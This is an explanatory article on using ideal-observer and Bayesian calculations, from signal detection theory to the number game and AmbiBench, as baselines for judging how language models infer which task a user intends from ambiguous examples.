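# Ideal observer baselines for judging how language models infer intended tasks

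## What an ideal observer is

An ideal observer is a calculation of the best possible inference from given evidence under stated assumptions. Perception researchers have used such calculations since the 1940s to judge how well people see and hear. In the 2020s, researchers began using them to judge how well language models infer which task a user has in mind.

Suppose a user shows a language model "The researcher is in the museum" with the label X and "The bear is in the meadow" with the label Y, then asks for the label of "The researcher is in the meadow". The answer is X if the user is sorting sentences by whether the subject is human, and Y if the user is sorting them by whether the place is indoors. The two examples fit both tasks equally well. What would the best possible guesser answer?

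That depends on what the guesser may assume about users. If both tasks are equally common, X and Y are equally good answers, and any guesser will be right half the time. If six users in ten sort by subject, the best answer is X, and it will be wrong for the other four. One more example can settle which task the user means. Once the user adds "The bear is in the museum" with the label X, only the indoor task fits, assuming the user labels correctly. An ideal observer therefore makes mistakes, sometimes many, when the evidence is ambiguous. Its error rate measures how hard the problem is given that evidence, so only errors beyond that rate count against a real guesser.

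The sentences follow the pattern of AmbiBench, a benchmark that Tamkin, Handa and colleagues built for *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (2022). The method of comparison is much older than language models.

### Faint lights and radar blips

The number of photons that reach the eye from a steady lamp varies at random from moment to moment, so even a perfect eye would sometimes miss a dim spot. De Vries and Rose worked out in the early 1940s that, for a perfect eye, the brightness a spot needs to be detected grows with the square root of the background's intensity, as Geisler (1989) recounts in *Sequential Ideal-Observer Analysis of Visual Discriminations*.

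The general theory came from the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan in the 1950s. Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall worked out the mathematics of ideal signal detectors there, and Wilson "Spike" Tanner applied it to human hearing and sight, according to a history in Acoustics Today (2021). In a typical problem, a radar operator must decide whether a blip on a noisy screen is a plane or nothing. Green and Swets's 1966 book is the classic account of this work, now known as signal detection theory.

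Signal detection theory separates how well a person can tell signal from noise from how readily the person says yes. A plain accuracy score combines the two. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives an example from a memory test. One participant recognizes 84 percent of the faces studied earlier and wrongly "recognizes" 16 percent of the new ones. Another recognizes 98 percent of the old faces but also half of the new ones. Averaged over old and new faces, the first participant's accuracy is 84 percent and the second's is 74 percent, but they differ only in how readily they say yes. Both have a sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"), of about 2, which means that the memory signals from old and new faces lie about two standard deviations apart on average.

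In 1958, Tanner and Birdsall used sensitivity (d′) to define efficiency, the standard measure of how close a real observer comes to the ideal. Efficiency is the square of the real observer's sensitivity divided by the square of the ideal observer's, for the same stimuli. A person who reaches a d′ of 1.5 where the ideal observer reaches 3 has an efficiency of (1.5 / 3)², or 25 percent.

When the evidence consists of many independent noisy samples, the square lets efficiency be read as a ratio of sample counts. Sensitivity grows with the square root of the number of samples, so this person does about as well as an ideal observer that receives a quarter of them. Kersten and Mamassian (2009) define efficiency in *Ideal Observer Theory* as the number of samples the ideal needs divided by the number the real observer needs for equal performance. The acoustical definition, ASA Standards' *efficiency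 of a detector*, likewise compares the signal strength each needs to perform equally well, so the ideal's value is in the numerator rather than the denominator, where Tanner and Birdsall put it. The detector under study may be a person or "any other decision-making creature or device", which can include a language model.

### What the comparison is for

For some decades, vision researchers paid the ideal observer less attention than its precision deserved, partly because it predicted human performance badly. Geisler answered that this was no reason to drop it, because an ideal observer models the physical limits on human performance and "is not a model of human performance" itself. Poor human performance doesn't make a correct calculation wrong, and a bad fit can be as useful as a good one because it shows that information is lost somewhere after the stage where the calculation stops.

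Geisler turned that remark into a procedure. A researcher computes ideal performance from the light that reaches the eye, then from the light that passes through the lens, then from the light that the photoreceptors absorb. Any drop in performance from one calculation to the next measures the task-relevant information lost at that stage. If people still do worse than an ideal observer placed at the photoreceptors, the remaining loss happens later, in the nerves and the brain.

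High efficiency can be just as revealing. In the early 1960s, Horace Barlow found that people tell light intensities apart at night so efficiently that he could rule out any explanation in which the retina needs more than a few photons to respond. Kersten and Mamassian count this among the method's successes.

The purposes of an ideal observer had settled by the time of *Characterizing the Effects of Stimulus and Neural Variability on Perceptual Performance* (Geisler, Burge and colleagues, 2014), a standard statement of the method. Researchers use an ideal observer to find which properties of a stimulus matter for a task and how an observer should use them, to set a benchmark, and to form hypotheses about how real observers work. *Ideal Observers and Efficiency* (Gold, Abbey and colleagues, 2009) stresses another use, making scores on different tasks comparable. A person may do worse on one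 task than on another because the stimuli carry less information or because the person uses that information less well. Dividing the person's performance by ideal performance removes the part due to the stimuli.

An ideal observer's score is an upper limit only for observers with the same information. Gold and colleagues describe ideal observers from which researchers deliberately withhold information, such as the depth in a three-dimensional scene. People can outperform these observers, but only by using the missing information. If a language model outscores its ideal observer over many trials, somebody has left information out of the calculation or given it the wrong assumptions. In a laboratory, the experimenter can avoid this by controlling how often each stimulus appears. Outside the laboratory, Geisler warned, measuring the information in a task "may be impossible" because nobody knows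 those frequencies. Measuring it is harder still when the task is to infer what a user wants.

### The calculation, with numbers

Each task the user might mean is a *hypothesis*, and the list of them is the *hypothesis space*. The *prior* is the probability of each hypothesis before any evidence. The *likelihood* is the probability of the evidence if a given hypothesis were true. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood and rescales the products to sum to one. The result is the *posterior*, the probability of each hypothesis after the evidence.

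In the earlier museum and meadow case, with all three labelled examples, suppose that six in ten users sort by subject, the rest sort by place, and every user mislabels one sentence in ten at random. The new sentence is still "The researcher is in the meadow".

| Task the user may mean | Prior | Likelihood of the three labels | Prior × likelihood | Posterior | Chance of X for the new sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
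| X if the subject is human | 0.60 | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 | 0.049 | 0.14 | 0.9 |
| X if the place is indoors | 0.40 | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 | 0.292 | 0.86 | 0.1 |

The first two examples contribute the same factors to both rows, so they leave the odds at the prior's six to four in favour of the subject task. The bear in the museum shifts the odds to six to one against that task, because a user who sorts by place would normally label that example X, while a user who sorts by subject would do so only by mistake.

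What remains is to predict the new label. The *posterior predictive* is the prediction for a new case, averaged over hypotheses by their posterior probability:

P(label | new sentence, examples) = Σ P(label | new sentence, task) × P(task | examples)

where the sum runs over all the tasks in the hypothesis space. Here the chance of X is 0.14 × 0.9 + 0.86 × 0.1, or about 0.21. A guesser who picked the likelier task and forgot the other would have said 0.1. That guesser would be overconfident, and would feel it most when a later example contradicted the choice.

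The best answer also depends on how bad each kind of error is. If all errors are equally bad, the ideal observer gives the most probable label, here Y. If missing an X is four times as bad for the user as a false X, the best answer is X, even though X is probably wrong. Kersten and Mamassian therefore include the severity of each error in the definition of an ideal observer, and an experimenter has to specify it to define "best".

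### From seeing to thinking

Around 1990 the psychologist John Anderson proposed a research program called rational analysis, which applies the same approach beyond vision, to memory, categorization and reasoning. It assumes that the mind is suited to its environment. The researcher specifies the goal of a mental process, describes the environment in which it works, assumes as little as possible about mental limits, and derives the best behaviour. The researcher then compares this behaviour with what people do and revises the description if the two disagree. The aim is to explain what a mental process is for, which doesn't require knowing the mechanism that carries it out.

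Bayesian models of concept learning applied the method to a problem similar to the puzzle of the two tasks. A child who hears an unfamiliar word for a Dalmatian cannot tell whether it means Dalmatians, dogs or animals. In experiments that Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum published in 2007, learners who heard the word for three different Dalmatians generalized it more narrowly than learners who heard it for one. An ideal observer does the same. If the word meant "dog", three Dalmatians in a row would be an odd coincidence, so the likelihood favours the narrow meaning. The examples make "dog" improbable but don't rule it out.

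To build an ideal observer in this wider sense, a researcher must specify exactly what information a mind has to work with. *Language Processing as Cue Integration* emphasizes this advantage in extending ideal observers from perception to language. Ideal observer models have not shown that people are ideal. Researchers have found that people reason as Bayes' rule prescribes in some cases and depart from it in others, and psychologists still dispute how much either finding explains.

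### The same question for language models

In *in-context learning*, a language model picks up a task from material in the prompt without any change to its weights, the numbers set by training. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) explains that researchers contrast this with in-weights learning, in which training adjusts the weights. In the familiar form of in-context learning, the prompt contains a few examples followed by a new case. Ozelim and Zenil (2026), in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, point out that a right answer in that setting is hard to interpret because the model may have inferred the rule or retrieved a surface pattern that happens to fit. An ideal observer specifies what the examples justify believing, whereas most benchmarks supply only the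 intended answer.

There is a theoretical reason to expect language models to resemble ideal observers. According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), if training draws many tasks from some prior, the model that predicts best on average is one whose outputs approximate the posterior predictive. Such a model maps prompts to roughly the predictions that Bayes' rule would give, but it need not apply the rule internally. Its predictions depend on the mixture of tasks in its training. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports this kind of match in three settings where researchers trained models on known mixtures of tasks.

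The assumptions behind the ideal observer start to matter for commercial language models, which are not trained on such a tidy mixture. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) compares Meta's Llama 3.2 with an ideal observer on a series of numbers whose source switches partway through. Under standard assumptions, the ideal observer keeps a running average of all the numbers so far, so it adjusts slowly. Llama adjusted to the new values much faster. This clearly departs from that ideal, but an ideal observer that assumed the source could switch would also have discounted the old numbers.

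The museum prompt is a case of *task ambiguity*, meaning that several tasks fit everything the user has said or shown. Tamkin and colleagues distinguish this from a clear task with an ambiguous input. For example, a reader asked whom "her" refers to in "the nurse handed the doctor her phone" knows what the task is, but the sentence does not contain the answer. The museum and meadow sentences are clear, but it is unclear what the user wants done with them. More labelled examples can resolve task ambiguity, but they cannot reveal whose phone it was.

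### Two meanings of "oracle"

Researchers use the word "oracle" for two kinds of reference that they compare a model with. A *Bayesian oracle* is an ideal observer that receives the same evidence as the model and does not know the true answer. Tamkin and colleagues use a reference of this kind, which answers at chance until only one task fits the examples, and perfectly from then on. A *known-answer oracle* receives the true task or parameters, so it can do better than any observer that must infer them from the evidence.

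Comparing a model with an ideal observer instead of an oracle that knows the answer can change the verdict on the model. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had models recommend one of three flights to a simulated user whose tastes they could learn only from the user's choices. Their oracle knows those tastes and is always right. Their Bayesian Assistant, which sees only the choices, is right 58 percent of the time after one round and 81 percent after five. Gemma 2 9B, a small model from 2024, scored 37 percent after one round, barely above chance. That is 63 points below the oracle, but 42 of those points are unattainable for any observer who has seen only one choice, so the model was 21 points below the ideal. After five rounds it still scored 37 percent, and was now 44 points below the ideal. Its distance from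 the oracle had not changed, so a researcher who looked only at that distance would miss that the model had failed to learn from the extra choices.

*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) makes the same distinction mathematically. It splits a model's prediction error into a Bayes gap and a posterior variance. The Bayes gap is the difference between the model and the best predictor given the same context. The posterior variance is the same for every model and shrinks as the context grows.

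Usage has not settled since. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) keeps "oracle" for the user's true choice. Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026), in *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, use it for a Bayesian calculation that receives the true settings of the prior but still has to infer the task from examples. This calculation has an advantage over the model, though a smaller one than knowing the answer. They also report a second calculation, which gets the same data as the model and has to estimate those settings itself. The second calculation is the Bayesian oracle as defined above.

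## Listing the tasks the examples could mean

To build an ideal observer, a researcher first lists the tasks the examples could mean. These tasks form the hypothesis space. The rest of the calculation depends on this list because Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among the tasks on it. A task left off the list keeps a probability of zero no matter what examples the user gives.

AmbiBench has a deliberately short list of possible tasks. Tamkin and colleagues generated every sentence from one of three templates. Each template varies two features, exactly one of which determines the label, so there are six features in all. The template behind the museum and meadow sentences combines a subject with a location. Another combines a religious or secular leader with the gender of a pronoun, and the third combines a proper or common noun with the presence or absence of a negation, as in "Paul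 Atreides may not be in the film studio".

### What people and models did with it

The benchmark has two tests. In the first, the learner sees two sentences whose labels fit both features of a pair, then has to label a third sentence for which the two features give different labels. The instruction either names the deciding feature or leaves it out. In the second test, the instruction always leaves the feature out, and the learner labels up to 20 sentences, seeing the correct label after each guess. Each model answered 720 prompts per condition. Each human participant was recruited online and saw only one prompt, so nobody could apply what they learned from one prompt to another.

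The models date from 2022 or earlier, so their scores are out of date. When the instruction named the feature, people made almost no mistakes, and only OpenAI's largest models trained on human feedback came close. When people and models had to learn from examples, one of those models, text-davinci-002, clearly beat the 96 participants, who did about as well as much weaker models. Tamkin and colleagues warned against calling this superhuman, since 20 near-identical sentences can tire a person. All the models fell well short of the Bayesian oracle. A later version of the paper adds Google's Flan-T5, which did worse than the participants.

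Tamkin and colleagues suspected that training on human feedback had helped because the feedback data contained ambiguous instructions followed by examples that cleared them up. To test this, they fine-tuned davinci, an OpenAI model without such training, on 272 ambiguous prompts from two of the three pairs and evaluated it on the third. The fine-tuned model caught up with text-davinci-002 and appeared to beat it over the first eight examples. A control model did not improve when fine-tuned on the same kinds of sentences with only one feature varying within each prompt, which removed the ambiguity about which of two features mattered.

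The control makes this strong evidence about what kind of data helps. It is weaker evidence of a general skill because the unseen pair had the same structure as the training pairs. A model could have learned that one of two varying features decides the label, which is most of what the oracle's hypothesis space contains.

### The ideal curve

In the second test, which uses the subject and location sentences, the list has four entries: X for humans, X for animals, X for indoor places, and X for outdoor places. There are four because either feature could determine the label, and the two labels could be assigned either way. All four are equally likely at the start, so even the best possible guesser has a 50% chance of getting the first label right.

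Suppose the first sentence is "The hawk is in the canyon" and its label is X. Two tasks survive, X for animals and X for outdoor places. A second sentence about a duck in a meadow cannot separate them, since both tasks give it an X. A hiker in a meadow does separate them. AmbiBench draws the two features independently, each value with probability one half, so every sentence after the first has an even chance of settling the matter:

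P(task still unsettled after n examples) = 1/2^(n−1), for n of at least 1

An unsettled task doesn't leave the ideal observer helpless. Half of all new sentences are like the duck in the meadow, and on those the observer is certain of the label even though it cannot tell which task is the right one. On the other half it has to guess. Its accuracy while the task is unsettled is therefore 75 percent, and over all prompts:

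ideal accuracy after n examples = 1 − (1/4) × 1/2^(n−1)

Tamkin and colleagues say their oracle performs "at chance" until the examples identify the task. If that means 50 percent, the 1/4 in the formula becomes 1/2, and the curve is lower.

| Labelled examples seen | Task still unsettled | Ideal accuracy on the next sentence | Accuracy with 50 percent guessing until settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
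| 1 | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 87.5% | 75% |
| 3 | 25% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 96.9% | 93.8% |
| 5 | 6.3% | 98.4% | 96.9% |

The lower curve is the ideal curve delayed by one example. Over a run of 20 sentences, the ideal observer makes 1 mistake on average, and the observer that guesses until the task is settled makes 1.5.

The published ceiling may not have been too low, because the paper gives no formula for the oracle and "chance" has another natural reading. A learner that picks one of the two surviving tasks at random and applies it is right 75 percent of the time, as often as the ideal observer. The main finding holds under either reading, because models that fall short of the lower curve fall even further short of the higher one. The problem doesn't arise in the first test, because the sentence to be labelled always separates the two tasks. Without a useful instruction,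 the correct ceiling there is 50 percent.

### Rivals the oracle never has to consider

The oracle also has an advantage that doesn't appear in the formula. Its list contains only four tasks because the designers know how they built the sentences. Participants and models read only that the label depends on whether the sentence "contains a" something, without being told the category. After reading the sentence about the hawk in the canyon, they could take that something to be a hawk, a bird or a canyon. A participant might also suspect that the labels simply alternate.

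A longer list slows down even a perfect reasoner. Suppose the learner has to consider 32 rival features instead of one, and each varies as independently and evenly as those in AmbiBench. Every example after the first rules out half of the remaining rivals on average. It then takes six examples to reduce the expected number of rivals to one, the number AmbiBench's oracle faces after one example. Each doubling of the number of rivals adds about one more example. Some of the gap between the models and the oracle may therefore come from the models not knowing the list, and AmbiBench's results can't distinguish this from bad reasoning.

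One remedy is to tell the model which tasks are possible. *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (2025) tests models on number concepts with information about the hypothesis space in the prompt, so that the model and the ideal observer choose among similar candidates. This makes the test of inference fairer but less realistic, since a user who could list the candidate tasks could usually just name the right one.

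Researchers can also ask a model directly which task it infers. Tamkin and colleagues tried this after the twentieth example. The two best models could sometimes name the withheld category, especially when it was religious leaders or proper nouns, but they struggled with the other features. Models that labelled examples well did not always describe the task well.

### Lists written by hand

A hand-made list like AmbiBench's takes little work to write, anyone can check it, and the calculations are simple enough to do by hand. But the designer has to control the examples tightly, so that any task missing from the list soon stops fitting as examples are added.

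The possible tasks are harder to list for ordinary examples, because a researcher can easily write down two and forget a third. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) collects word pairs that fit more than one task. A user who writes "let: let" may want the verb in another tense or may want the word copied. The pair "menu: menu" could be a translation into French or a copy. The pair "university: 大学" is a correct translation into both Japanese and Chinese.

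Tamkin and colleagues give a case in which forgetting a possible task has consequences. An employee shows a model two commands that create online storage for colleagues. Both colleagues have Japanese names, and both commands place the storage in a data centre in Japan. The employee could want everything stored in Japan, or each person's data stored in a region that matches their name. Given a new colleague's name, text-davinci-002 sometimes chose Japan and sometimes another region. It chose another region far more often for white American names than for Indian or Greek ones. Few people listing the possible tasks for "create a storage bucket" would have thought to include guessing national origin.

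### Grammars, programs and proposals

A researcher who cannot list every task by hand can write a grammar that generates them. The grammar consists of basic parts, called primitives, such as "blue", "circle", "and" and "not", and rules for combining them. *Towards a universal language of concepts* (2026), a survey, traces the approach through the Rational Rules model of 2008, which performs Bayesian inference over logical rules generated by a grammar. A few primitives yield infinitely many rules, but the choice of primitives limits what those rules can be about. One grammar in the survey contains numbers, "successor", "predecessor", "more" and "less", so it cannot generate a rule about colour.

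The primitives also determine which tasks are easy. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) used 112 rules from an earlier experiment in which people learned which coloured shapes count as "wudsy". Some rules concern only the object ("circle or blue"), while others compare it with the rest of its set ("the only blue object"). The table gives the share of correct labels on the last quarter of the objects.

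| Learner | 34 rules about the object itself | 78 rules that compare objects |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93% | 79% |
| GPT-4, labels only | 99% | 74% |
| GPT-4, also stating its rule | 93% | 69% |
| Bayesian model with a grammar | 99% | 88% |

The Bayesian model's settings, including its allowance for noise, come from human data, so it is not quite a ceiling and is more useful here for the rules it arrives at. For the first group, it ended with a rule equivalent to the true one in 82 percent of cases, against 44 percent for GPT-4. GPT-4 did badly on the three rules with an exclusive "or", such as "circle or blue, but not both". The Bayesian model found them easily because its grammar favours short rules and contains "iff" ("if and only if"), which makes these rules short. Without "iff" they would be long and improbable, so some of the model's advantage on them came from the grammar writer's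 decision to include it.

GPT-4 seemed to search a different space of rules. Its stated rules matched its own labels about 96 percent of the time, so they are probably some evidence of how it sorted the objects. These rules were long combinations of features, such as "small blue rectangle or triangle", and none of its final rules compared objects. Loo and colleagues point out that people may do something similar, since few would expect a sorting game to depend on whether an object has "the same color as all other objects of the same shape".

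Grammars also make the ideal prediction hard to compute, because it is a sum over every rule and can't be calculated exactly when there are infinitely many. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (Lake, Jagadish and Jiang, 2026) avoids the sum by training a small neural network. Each training round draws a rule at random from the grammar, uses it to label some objects, and trains the network to predict the label of a further object from the labelled ones. After 200,000 rounds, the network approximates the posterior predictive without computing a posterior. However, some rules in the grammar may never be drawn, so they can be missing from the approximation in practice.

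The posterior can be computed exactly when the space of tasks is finite. Ozelim and Zenil do this by enumerating all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions for a tiny computer, though the result depends on their choice of machine, prior and length limit. In games such as 20 Questions, the answer could be almost anything, so no fixed list can cover the possibilities, but a language model can propose candidates. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (Ellis, 2023) matches human judgments about number concepts with only 50 to 100 proposals in plain English, while the original hand-built model used more than 5,000 hypotheses.

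This shortcut works only if the proposals cover most of the posterior probability. A researcher can check this by drawing more proposals and seeing whether the predictions change. Having the tested model propose the candidates would be a mistake, because any task it failed to generate would also be missing from the baseline, and the model would look closer to ideal than it is.

### How a missing task shows itself

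Suppose a user of the AmbiBench sentences wants X only for animals outdoors. The user gives X to the hawk in the canyon, Y to a duck in a museum and Y to a hiker in a meadow. None of the four listed tasks fits all three labels. If the ideal observer assumes that users never make mistakes, every task's probability becomes zero and Bayes' rule requires dividing by zero, a failure that is hard to overlook.

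Most ideal observers allow for some mistakes, which makes the failure harder to notice. If we assume, as in the museum example, that users mislabel one sentence in ten, "X for animals" and "X for outdoor places" each end up at 45 percent, and the two reversed tasks get 5 percent each. This looks like ordinary uncertainty between two good candidates, but both are wrong. More examples reveal the problem, because each of the two tasks contradicts the user on a quarter of all sentences. The user therefore seems to make mistakes two and a half times as often as the calculation assumes, and always on the same kinds of sentence.

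According to Lake and colleagues, the best earlier Bayesian model of the experiment on "wudsy" objects treated about half of people's labels as random noise. That share is implausibly high, even allowing for lapses in concentration, and suggests that people were using rules, or ways of choosing between rules, that the model did not contain. When Lake and colleagues trained their network further on people's answers, it predicted new answers better than any of the 21 earlier models did.

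A second symptom is that an "ideal" learner does worse than real ones. The network that Lake and colleagues trained on rules from the grammar labelled 69 percent of objects correctly, while people averaged 78 percent and a learner who always answered "no" would score 56 percent. The averages may not cover exactly the same objects, so the nine-point gap is approximate. Lake and colleagues trace the network's low score to rules that were very improbable under the grammar or outside it altogether. For instance, the sampled rules never included one that matched "the largest blue object in the set", so the network fell back on the nearest rule it had and partly accepted a blue object that was not the largest.

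The fallback can also be a rule that no object satisfies. For the rule "the only blue object", the Bayesian model in Loo and colleagues' comparison settled on "larger than itself". This rule ignores color and answers "no" for every object, but that answer matched 86 percent of the labels the model had seen.

### Equal weights are a choice

Listing every possible task doesn't determine how probable each one is. AmbiBench's oracle assigns equal probability to the two features of a pair, which is correct for the benchmark because its designers picked the deciding feature at random. People had other expectations. In the first test, where the instruction didn't name the feature, they should have scored about 50 percent. They mostly did, but they scored 100 percent when the deciding feature was negation. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that people, unlike the models, find a "not" especially noticeable.

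The evidence is weak because the two versions of the first test had only 51 and 33 participants, or between five and nine per feature. If everyone had guessed, the chance of a perfect score on at least one of the six features would still have been about 1 percent with nine people per feature and 17 percent with five. The preference for negation also could not have raised the overall score. Each prompt in which negation decides the label is paired with one that has the same sentences but in which the type of noun decides it. The two correct answers are opposite, so a participant who always chose negation would get one right and the other wrong.

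The same bet may be a good one outside the benchmark. The word "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence, so a user who sorts sentences by hand may well care more about negation than about whether the subject is a proper noun. An ideal observer for real users would then give negation more weight, and the oracle with equal weights would make avoidable mistakes.

*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports a similar case with numbers. The prompt shows the pair 2 and 5 with the answer 2, and the pair 4 and 3 with the answer 4. The user may want the first number or the even one. The tested model chose the even number 0 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent when the examples ruled out "first". The researchers count the 0 percent as a failure because they intended the even number. An ideal observer that considered "first" only slightly more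 likely than "even" would also have scored 0 percent.

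## Setting the prior and the likelihood

The likelihood of an example depends on what task the user has in mind and how the user picks examples. A user who offers 16 as an example of the numbers they want could have offered a different number, so knowing that a task fits 16 isn't enough to determine how probable that choice was. Two ideal observers with the same list of tasks and the same prior can therefore draw different conclusions from the same prompt if they make different assumptions about how users pick examples.

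### The number game

The standard illustration is a guessing game from *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*. Tenenbaum asked eight people to imagine a computer program that accepts only some of the numbers from 1 to 100. They saw one or four numbers that the program accepts, then rated how likely it was to accept each of 30 others.

After seeing only the number 16, people were unsure about almost everything, though they rated 8 a little more likely to be accepted than 9, and 17 more likely than 87. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, they were nearly certain that the program accepts only powers of two. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, they accepted nearby numbers, and their confidence faded two or three numbers beyond either end. Logic alone can't explain this, because "even numbers" and "numbers under 80" fit 16, 8, 2 and 64 just as well as "powers of two".

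Tenenbaum's Bayesian model has 5,083 hypotheses, each a set of numbers. Thirty-three are rules, such as odd numbers, primes, squares, multiples of seven, powers of two and numbers ending in 3. The other 5,050 are intervals, one for every pair of end points.

The prior assigns a share λ of the probability to the rules, divided equally among them. The intervals receive the rest, with more for those about ten numbers long than for very short or very long ones. With λ at one half, as in Tenenbaum's paper, a single rule starts out about 150 times as probable as an average interval. The choice of λ is a matter of judgment. Murphy's lecture notes, *Bayesian concept learning* (2007), use a version with λ at two thirds, which is also the default in the Gureckis Lab's teaching version of the game.

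The posterior predictive probability that the program accepts a new number is the total posterior probability of all the sets that contain that number.

### The size principle

Suppose someone draws the examples at random from the numbers the program accepts. If the program accepts the six powers of two, the chance of drawing 16 is 1/6. If it accepts the fifty even numbers, the chance is 1/50. So 16 is 50/6, or 8.3, times as likely under "powers of two". Each further power of two multiplies the odds by the same factor:

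odds for "powers of two" over "even numbers" after n examples = (50/6)ⁿ

The two rules start with equal priors, so the posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio, which is 8.3 to one after one example, 69 to one after two, and about 4,800 to one after four. Tenenbaum calls this the *size principle*: among hypotheses that fit all the examples, the smaller one has an advantage that grows exponentially with the number of examples. The same effect leads learners to infer a narrower meaning for an unfamiliar word when they hear it applied to three Dalmatians in a row.

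The principle also explains why people sometimes generalize sharply and sometimes gradually. The smallest interval around 16, 23, 19 and 20 runs from 16 to 23 and contains eight numbers. The interval from 15 to 24 contains ten, so the four examples favour the smaller interval by only 2.4 to one, before accounting for the prior. Dozens of similar intervals keep some probability, and averaging over them makes generalization fall off gradually beyond each end.

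Tenenbaum tested the model's two parts by removing them one at a time. The full model accounted for 91 percent of the variation in people's ratings. A version without the size principle accounted for 74 percent, because it did not become more certain with more examples. A version that kept the size principle but used only the smallest set that fits, and so accepts only 16 after seeing a single 16, accounted for 47 percent.

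The size principle needs a prior to keep it from favoring hypotheses that are too narrow. "Powers of two except 32" contains five numbers, so the examples 16, 8, 2 and 64 are twice as likely under it as under "powers of two". Under a hypothesis containing only those four numbers, they are five times as likely as under "powers of two". The observer still prefers "powers of two" only because the prior gives the other two hypotheses a low probability, as they are odd things for anyone to have in mind. The lower that probability, the more examples the observer needs before switching. If "except 32" starts out a thousand times less probable than the plain rule, the observer should switch to it after about 38 examples without a 32.

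So far, one stray number rules out a hypothesis completely, which is too strict for real users. Ellis softened the likelihood by assuming that a small share of examples, ε, come from anywhere between 1 and 100:

P(example | concept) = (1 − ε) / size of concept + ε / 100, if the concept contains the example, and ε / 100 otherwise

Suppose a user types 16, 8, 2, 64 and 10. If ε, the assumed rate of typing errors, is zero, the 10 rules out "powers of two" and "even numbers" wins. If ε is 5 percent, "powers of two" still leads by about 110 to one, and the 10 is probably a slip.

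### Indifferent choice

Now suppose that a random number generator produced 16, 8, 2 and 64 without regard to the concept, and the program then labelled each one "accepted". Each number had a 1 in 100 chance of being drawn whatever the program accepts, so the odds between "powers of two" and "even numbers" stay at 1 however many examples there are, as long as they are all powers of two. Only a number that the two rules label differently, such as 10, can change the odds.

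Researchers call this weak sampling, and they call random draws from the concept strong sampling. In an example from Murphy, the only hypotheses are powers of two, even numbers and all numbers up to 100, with equal priors. Under weak sampling, observing 16, 8, 2 and 64 leaves each hypothesis with a probability of one third. The number 88 fits two of the hypotheses, so the probability that it belongs to the concept is two thirds. The number 87 fits only one, so its probability is one third, and observing more powers of two would never lower it.

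An observer does not need to be certain which process produced the examples. Four numbers drawn uniformly at random from 1 to 100 would all be powers of two about once in 77,000 attempts, so these four numbers are good evidence that someone chose them with the concept in mind.

AmbiBench is a case of indifferent choice. Its software draws each sentence without regard to the task and then attaches the label. Only the labels are therefore evidence about the task, and applying the size principle would be a mistake. Lake and colleagues had to make the same distinction among their own experiments. Their model of the number game includes the probability of drawing each number, while their models of labelled objects take the objects as given and include only the probability of each label.

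### When the user wants to be understood

A person who writes examples for a language model may paste in the first rows of a spreadsheet, which is close to indifferent choice. But the person may also pick examples that make the task clear. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, worked out what a learner should infer from a helpful teacher. The teacher prefers examples that would lead the learner to the right hypothesis, and the learner interprets the examples knowing this:

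P(teacher picks example | hypothesis) ∝ P(learner believes hypothesis | example)^α

P(learner believes hypothesis | example) ∝ P(teacher picks example | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis)

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", and α measures how strongly the teacher favours the best examples. When α = 0, the teacher picks at random from the examples that fit. Shafto and colleagues used α = 1 throughout. Since each line depends on the other, they start with a teacher who chooses at random and repeat the two calculations until the numbers stop changing.

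A small case with the AmbiBench sentences shows how much this can matter. A user gives one example, "The hawk is in the canyon", with the label X. The user wants X either for all animals or only for animals outdoors, and seven in ten users want it for all animals. Animals are outdoors in half the sentences, and users make no labeling mistakes. The model must label "The duck is in the museum".

| How the user picked the example | Chance of an outdoor animal if X means "animals" | Chance if X means "animals outdoors" | Posterior of "animals" | Best label for the duck |
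|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any sentence, then labelled it | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.70 | X |
| At random from the X sentences | 0.50 | 1 | 0.54 | X |
| Helpfully, after one round of reasoning | 0.35 | 1 | 0.45 | Y |
| Helpfully, repeated until stable | 0.29 | 1 | 0.40 | Y |

In the third row, the teacher considers a learner who assumes random choice. If the user means all animals, the hawk would give this learner 54 percent confidence in the right answer, while an animal indoors would give 100 percent. The user therefore picks the hawk with probability 0.54 / (0.54 + 1), or 0.35. A user who means only outdoor animals has to show an outdoor animal, like the hawk. The learner reasons that someone who meant all animals would probably have shown the duck in the museum, and changes its answer to Y.

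If the user in fact pasted in an arbitrary sentence, wrongly assuming helpfulness lowers accuracy from 70 percent (answering X) to 30 percent (answering Y). A language model that answers X here may interpret the examples poorly, or it may assign a low probability to users choosing examples helpfully, and we can't tell which from the answer alone.

#### Do people choose and read examples this way?

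In one experiment by Shafto and colleagues, 18 students saw a rectangle and marked points to help someone else find it. As the theory predicts, points inside the rectangle clustered in its corners and points outside it lay close to its edges, whereas random choice would have scattered them. Other students learned from such points. Those who believed a teacher had picked two inside points drew rectangles with the points in the corners, but those who had picked the points themselves did not.

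A second experiment isolates the effect of believing that a teacher chose the examples. Participants saw three lines of different lengths and judged which other lengths belonged to the same category. They accepted a narrower range when told that a teacher had picked the lines than when told that lines from the same sets were random draws. This is good evidence that people adjust the likelihood to the source of the examples.

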